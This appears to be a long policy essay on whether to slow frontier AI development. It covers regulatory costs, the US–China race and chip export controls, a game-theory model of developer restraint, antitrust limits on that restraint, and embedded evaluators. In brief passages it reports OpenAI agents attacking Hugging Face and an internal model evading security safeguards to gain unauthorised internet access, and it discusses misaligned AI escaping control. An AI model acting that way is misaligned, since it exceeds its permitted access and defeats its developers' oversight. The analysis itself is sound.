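### Would a rule for frontier developers have the same effect?

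The GDPR results are weak evidence about a rule that covers only a handful of the largest AI companies. GDPR applied to very small developers, for whom a few thousand euros of legal advice could exceed an app's revenue, whereas even a $10 million audit would be a trivial expense for Anthropic.

The French results are more relevant to companies just below a threshold. If a company with $500 million in revenue kept a fifth of it as profit, the same audit would cost 10% of its profit, nearly four times the French burden. Such a company might put off growing or sell itself to a larger one. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by increasing the duties gradually with revenue. The leading developers are far past any such threshold and could only get below it by giving up most of their business.

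Neither set of studies can show how much a speed limit would reduce innovation. They measure the side effects of privacy and employment rules, whereas the purpose of a speed limit is to slow innovation. A cap on capability could delay the kind of radical advance that the French rules did not affect. It would also affect small companies indirectly, since a start-up can't sell a product that needs a model Anthropic is not allowed to train. Requiring large developers to publish test results would therefore probably reduce innovation less than these studies suggest, but the studies set no upper limit on how much innovation would be lost by making those developers slow down.

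### What aviation gained from safety rules

Safety rules can help an industry when customers fear its products and can't judge them themselves. Early American airlines and aircraft makers wanted federal regulation for this reason. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Passenger numbers rose quickly afterward, although better aircraft, airmail contracts and excitement over Charles Lindbergh's 1927 transatlantic flight also helped.

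AI might benefit in the same way where mistakes are serious. A hospital that can't test a model's safety itself might buy it sooner if an independent body had tested it. The effect would be weaker for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use without a safety certificate.

Certifying aircraft is also different from slowing their development. The 1926 law let manufacturers build faster aircraft as long as they were safe. In 1973, the US government did restrict speed, banning civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. High fuel costs would have held supersonic travel back anyway, but the ban removed many routes that might have been profitable.

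### Slowing the frontier or slowing its use

In the near future, most of AI's benefits may come from wider use of models that already exist. For example, suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to go through trials and approval. If existing models cut discovery to two years, patients would get the drug after 10 years instead of 12. A better model that cut discovery to one year would save only one more year, while shortening trials and approval by a quarter would save two years without a new model.

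Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates, since most new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. This weakens the claim that every day of delay in frontier AI development causes deaths today.

A limit on frontier development could speed up the use of existing models. In Gan's model of the race, a laboratory that uses less computing power for capability research has more available to serve its customers. Existing models might then become cheaper, and companies would have more time to learn how to use them well. By contrast, a law that required official approval for every medical or legal use would delay the benefits of today's models without slowing the race to build stronger ones.

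Advocates of speed reply that later benefits depend on frontier gains now. In Jones's and Bostrom's models, the prospect of much longer lives makes the largest risks acceptable, and no existing AI system can extend lives that much. Cheap AI models also depend on expensive ones. The price of matching GPT-3.5 fell steeply, but only after OpenAI had built it. If developers reach the next level of capability a year late, the cheap version will probably be late too.

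This is a good argument, and it means a frontier limit would hold back innovation even if nobody noticed at first. But a two-year limit would delay those later benefits by about two years, whereas a permanent ban would prevent them altogether. Bostrom fears that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent, because there would always be a reason to wait longer when the deadline came. Lawmakers could make that less likely by deciding at the start what evidence of safety would end the limit.

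## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The United States could probably slow down for a few months without losing its lead in AI to China. A pause of a year or more would risk that lead, unless China slowed down too or could not get enough chips to keep going.

### The argument for staying ahead

The argument against slowing down has four steps.

1. China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does.
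2. It is close enough to get there first if American companies slow down.
3. It would not slow down in return.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk from American haste.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case early and in full in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and feared that a dictatorship with that advantage could last indefinitely. He also argued that a "healthy lead" was good for safety, because the leader could use part of it for alignment work at the critical moment. He thought such a lead could also let Washington negotiate international safety rules.

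Later versions of the argument usually still stress the rivalry but leave out the plan to use the lead. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two months later, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

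### Is China racing for the same prize?

Chinese policy documents mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no target for AGI. But in April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, urged officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and to its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, though it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot.

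Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba was working towards superintelligence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not seem to be racing, at least in public. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, though a large one would need a lot of chips. A country could also reach AGI without aiming for it, because companies that want to sell useful products keep improving their general models. It is therefore doubtful that Beijing intends to race, but slowing down could still hand China the lead if Chinese companies are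 close enough behind.

### How large is the gap in computing power?

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 81,000. In November 2026, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

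The world's largest data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. The record has doubled every seven months since then, but Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 in early 2028. If the record keeps growing at that rate and the forecast is right, Horinger will then have about 3% of the largest data centre's computing power.

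One site is a poor measure of a country's computing power, since a developer can use several data centres or rent computing power abroad. The gap in chip production is even larger. AI chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's.

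Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. But Huawei's chips are already useful for running models for customers. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that they handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

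### Export controls

The size of the gap depends partly on what the United States allows companies to sell to China. Its export controls require licences for advanced AI chips, and the best chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

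China has ordered few H200s so far. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. That effort is a drawback of the controls as well as a sign that they matter, because a country that expects to lose its supplier has a strong reason to replace it. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce such limits unless the companies that rent out chips have to identify their customers.

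People who want to slow AI down have a reason to support chip export controls, even if they dislike the rivalry between the US and China behind them. The fewer chips China can get, the longer American developers can pause without losing their lead.

### Why are Chinese models so close?

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Doctorow cites an estimate that the best Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind the best American ones. Amazon released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, The Rundown AI reported.

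One likely reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. A White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), of distilling American models on a similar scale. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

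Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had narrowed the gap. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even without distillation, repeating an advance would be cheaper than making it first, because the follower knows what works and can skip the failed experiments.

If copying explains much of China's progress, racing is a poor way to extend the American lead, because each better American model also gives Chinese developers something better to copy. Slowing down would remove some of that help. But a Chinese company could still catch up with the leaders by copying, and would need its own discoveries only to overtake them.

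### How long a pause could the lead survive?

Suppose the best Chinese models match what American developers had *L* months ago. The Americans stop improving their models for *P* months, while the Chinese continue at a speed *s*, measured as a share of the normal American pace. During the pause, the Chinese make *s* × *P* months of progress, so the lead survives only if

*s* < *L*/*P*.

| American lead (*L*) | 3-month pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause |
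|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | *s* below 133% | *s* below 67% | *s* below 33% |
| 8 months | *s* below 267% | *s* below 133% | *s* below 67% |
| 12 months | *s* below 400% | *s* below 200% | *s* below 100% |

If Chinese developers have stayed a steady four months behind, they have been moving at about the American pace. At that speed, they would catch up four months into an American pause. A three-month pause would leave American developers one month ahead, but a six-month pause would preserve a lead only if Chinese developers slowed by more than a third.

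The American lead would last longer under a partial slowdown than under a full pause. If the Americans worked at three-quarters of their normal pace for a year and the Chinese didn't slow down, the lead would shrink by three months instead of twelve.

The four-month figure compares public models. Unreleased American models may make the real lead longer, while theft of those models could erase it. Chinese developers' pace would also change during a pause. They could keep learning from existing American models while they were behind, but their shortage of chips would matter more as they caught up.

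American companies could lose the lead for a few months and still regain it, because they would have far more computing power and could move faster once they resumed. But if AI is improving itself quickly by then, even a brief Chinese lead could grow.

### Would China slow down too?

Xi Jinping has publicly asked for safeguards and cooperation. At the White House in September, he urged that AI stay "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). On 19 November, he repeated the request in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

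Xi's words are weak evidence, because a country that is behind would like the one ahead to slow down. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be more convincing. But the United States has not tested his sincerity by proposing a joint limit.

Trump instead rejected cooperation just after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the country can pause briefly without losing it. If the lead is only a few months, a pause is riskier, but racing has so far not produced the comfortable margin Aschenbrenner wanted.

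The summit did produce two modest agreements, which set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

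The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese company as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, US officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year.

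Nobody knows whether China would slow down in return. Its government delays public AI services for its own reasons, through security assessments, but slowing the development of its best models would be a much larger sacrifice.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points. Racing would then be better only if a Chinese lead were more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. The slowdown is therefore the better choice for someone who expects a Chinese lead to mean lost trade and influence, but perhaps not for someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

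The 5 points also depend on how careful Chinese developers are. If a careless Chinese company took the lead, the slowdown might reduce the total risk very little, but it would reduce the risk more if Chinese developers were at least as careful as American ones.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons to think that racing is the worse choice:

- **The United States could lose.** At most one country can win a race, and starting one may push China to compete harder.
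- **The race could cause a war.** Countries might hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time, misjudge which of them was stronger, or attack because they feared falling behind. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to start.
- **Humans could lose control of AI.** Developers in a race have less time for alignment, and a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster whichever country built it.

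The paper concedes that a deliberate war over AI may be unlikely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But it points out that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before the United States wins, and on the US government using its lead for safety.

*The Manhattan Trap*, written by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in late 2024, similarly argues that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country disarm another, the second country has a reason to attack before the system is ready. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever did control it could overpower the courts and voters of their own country.

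This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence to decide everything. It is weaker against people who expect AI to be an ordinary military and economic advantage, because racing is less dangerous if they are right. But a few months' delay would also matter less in that case.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead of a race to dominance. If one country seemed close to using AI to control the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would try to gain such control. The authors call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

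If the threat worked, a slowdown would be less risky, because the United States could stop China from turning a lead into dominance. But the same threat would apply to an American attempt at dominance, so perhaps neither country could win the race.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A country can usually tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but with AI it would have to judge how close a rival's private research was to a breakthrough. Attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary training run, and attacking too late would achieve nothing. A developer with copies of its model in several places could also resume work after losing one. Researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks alone would be enough.

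*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* favours sharing safety research, which the United States could do without slowing down or trusting China. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too. Sharing a method for catching misaligned agents could protect Americans in the same way. A method that also made models better at following instructions would be harder to share safely, because it would make Chinese models more useful.

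## Can rival developers slow down without being made to?

Rival developers can slow down for a few weeks by choice, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in autumn 2026. I doubt a voluntary slowdown would last a year, because rivals can't see each other's unreleased models and antitrust law limits what they may promise one another.

### When restraint pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time in response to the other.

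The capability frontier is the level of the more advanced company's AI. The safety threshold is the level of AI that people know how to handle safely, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as research and institutions improve. The frontier is dangerous only when it is above the threshold, where there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good.

Racing makes a company's own profit grow at a rate α, while a racing rival reduces that growth by β. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow at α − β if both race. If both keep exactly level with the safety threshold, which the model calls pacing, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. With a discount rate *r* and a hazard λ, each dollar of current profit makes the company worth

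racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when the bottom of its fraction is no larger than the bottom of the other, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability (*g* = 0.5) and joint racing makes profits grow by 5% per period (α − β = 0.05). Pacing then lowers growth by 2.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for both companies if the hazard of racing is at least 2.5% per period. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.8, a hazard of 1% would be enough.

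In the full model, the danger can increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. λ is then the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

### Racing, pacing or either

The 2.5% figure compares both companies racing with both pacing. A leader that slows down alone loses more, because its rival keeps taking its customers. Its growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, which is 7.5 percentage points if α is 0.15 and β is 0.10.

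Below 2.5%, only racing can last, because either company would gain by breaking away from a joint slowdown. Above 7.5%, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would keep racing, so permanent racing is unstable. Between the two figures, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone.

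Even a small loss from slowing down alone can keep a developer from doing it. In one of the paper's examples from the middle region, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

I calculated the values below from the paper's formulas, using a discount rate of 10% per period and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold.

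| Hazard per period | Value of racing, per dollar of current profit | Value of pacing | What can last if rivals see each other's progress | Longest delay in seeing it that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14.29 | $13.33 | Racing | Pacing can't last |
| 3% | $12.50 | $13.33 | Either | 1.4 periods |
| 5% | $10.00 | $13.33 | Either | 8.1 periods |
| 10% | $6.67 | $13.33 | Pacing | Any |

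The last column comes from a version of the model in which a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI model. A company that breaks its word can then build a lead before anyone responds. With *g* = 0.5, six hidden months give it a lead of three months. At a hazard of 3%, the incentive to cheat ends restraint once the delay in seeing a rival's progress exceeds 1.4 periods. Hidden progress also makes joint racing a stable outcome at every level of hazard, even 10%.

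Restraint is easier to start early. When one company is ahead, the pacing strategy requires it to wait while its rival races to catch up. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader won't wait, because it would lose growth and still face the danger from existing systems. This is a problem for anyone who wants to delay a pause until late in development, when safety researchers could learn the most from it.

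### What the companies have tried

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The number of signatures rose from 1,224 to 1,386. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

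On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
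3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. In the middle region of the model, such statements could matter a lot, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects from the others. But a company that planned to race could easily make the same statement, because it would also like its rivals to slow down.

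The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should ensure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
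- **An internal check.** Another team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord imposes no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text allows that laws might eventually make sense, and that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

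### Waiting periods

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a more specific measure, a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

The rule targets recursive self-improvement, and it slows research more as that process speeds up. Researchers must wait before using each new model, but they can still use the previous one in the meantime. If the new model would make them 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back only about 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, the same wait sets research back seven days, and a 75-day wait sets it back more than five weeks.

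Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). More than 100 employees moved to safety work, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was unfinished. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

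It is substantial as a commercial sacrifice, but probably not as a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each measure would delay AI progress:

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
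| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research would continue. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the ranking is believable, because a waiting period interrupts the process that makes progress accelerate, while a delay to one training run happens only once.

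*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model evaded security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The delay, like OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack, was a response to a failure.

### The critics

Olle Haggstrom thinks Amodei's proposals do far too little. Lifland holds a similar view because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Anyone who thinks a year or two of alignment work would be enough can reasonably ask for much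 less.

David Karpf objects to companies setting the pace at all. The model strengthens his case, even though it shows that restraint is possible. Its companies count only their own profits, so in the example above they race when the hazard is 2% per period. If a period is a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 18%. The public would bear most of the loss and might want companies to pace themselves at a far lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they took some of society's losses into account, which liability or a tax could make them do.

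David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from the accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He is right that its checks could improve safety without a new law. A board committee that hears directly from auditors might have paid more attention to the warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed. But a company could pass all four checks and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

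Semafor traced the companies' positions on pacing to how they make money, which could be a reason to distrust their motives. The companies in the model hold back purely for profit, and their restraint still works. But restraint based on profit lasts only as long as it is profitable.

### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. If the leading developers promised one another to hold back better models for 60 days, a court might treat that as a limit on output.

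A safety motive is an unreliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Private plaintiffs could also recover three times their losses from the companies, and four consumers are already suing over the alleged slowdown pact.

One company may still slow down alone and announce it. If its rivals see this and independently do the same, they generally haven't broken the law. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model works much like this, because neither company signs anything and each watches the other. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how a few petrol stations can keep prices high without meeting. But a plaintiff can present public appeals for everyone to slow down as evidence of a secret agreement.

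The law is a bigger problem for more organised schemes. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting precautions in place and meeting safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure. Warning rivals about a danger is fairly easy to defend legally, but an agreement that they will all stop work is much riskier.

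A president's approval of the accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. Their regular meetings under the accord would carry less antitrust risk if they discussed testing methods and incidents instead of release dates. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already allows a president to sponsor certain voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Companies may also lobby together for a law that sets the pace for all of them.

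### What embedded evaluators can verify

Embedded evaluators could help detect hidden progress. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

An evaluator with an employee's access could check a 14-day wait fairly easily, since computer logs show which model did which work. The evaluator could also confirm the size of a training run, look for undisclosed incidents, and examine the company's training methods as well as its finished models. Deciding whether an experiment was for safety or capability would be harder, because the same work can serve both. No amount of access would let an evaluator certify that a very capable model is aligned, since nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

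Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could make restraint easier by revealing progress before deployment. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, and the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic largely prevented that. A short statement might be enough, such as one that a company had started no training run above an agreed size that month. It would reassure rivals without teaching them anything useful. But every major developer would need to issue one, or secretive companies could take advantage of the open ones.

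### How closely the market fits the model

The leading American companies meet a few of the model's conditions. Their public AI systems are close in capability, so a leader wouldn't have to wait long for the others, and each company could speed up again if a rival cheated. At least some of them also take the risk of a shared disaster seriously. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus, according to Basu.

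The assumed growth in profits fits AI much less well, because a 5% gain per period suits a mature industry and AI companies hope for far more. If racing doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and with *g* = 0.5 the companies would prefer pacing only once the hazard reached about 35% a year. The model can't describe such a boom exactly, because it requires profits to grow more slowly than the discount rate, but it does imply that companies will accept more danger when they expect more money from the next AI system.

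Investors can make this worse. When danger keeps growing above the threshold, impatient companies are more inclined to race, because the worst of it comes later. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares fell below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the 14-day wait. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of investor pressure.

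Nobody knows where the real safety threshold is, either. In the model, both companies can see it and can tell immediately whether a rival has crossed it. But one company may honestly consider an AI model safe while another thinks it reckless. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because rivals can count days without agreeing on how dangerous an AI model is. They would still have to agree on which models are capable enough to require one.

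Finally, the model has only two companies, while the real race has at least five American developers and several Chinese ones, any of which could keep going. The six companies that signed the accord did not include Microsoft or any Chinese developer. Each additional company makes restraint harder to monitor, and Gan's finding that one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone suggests that a few holdouts could undo much of the benefit.
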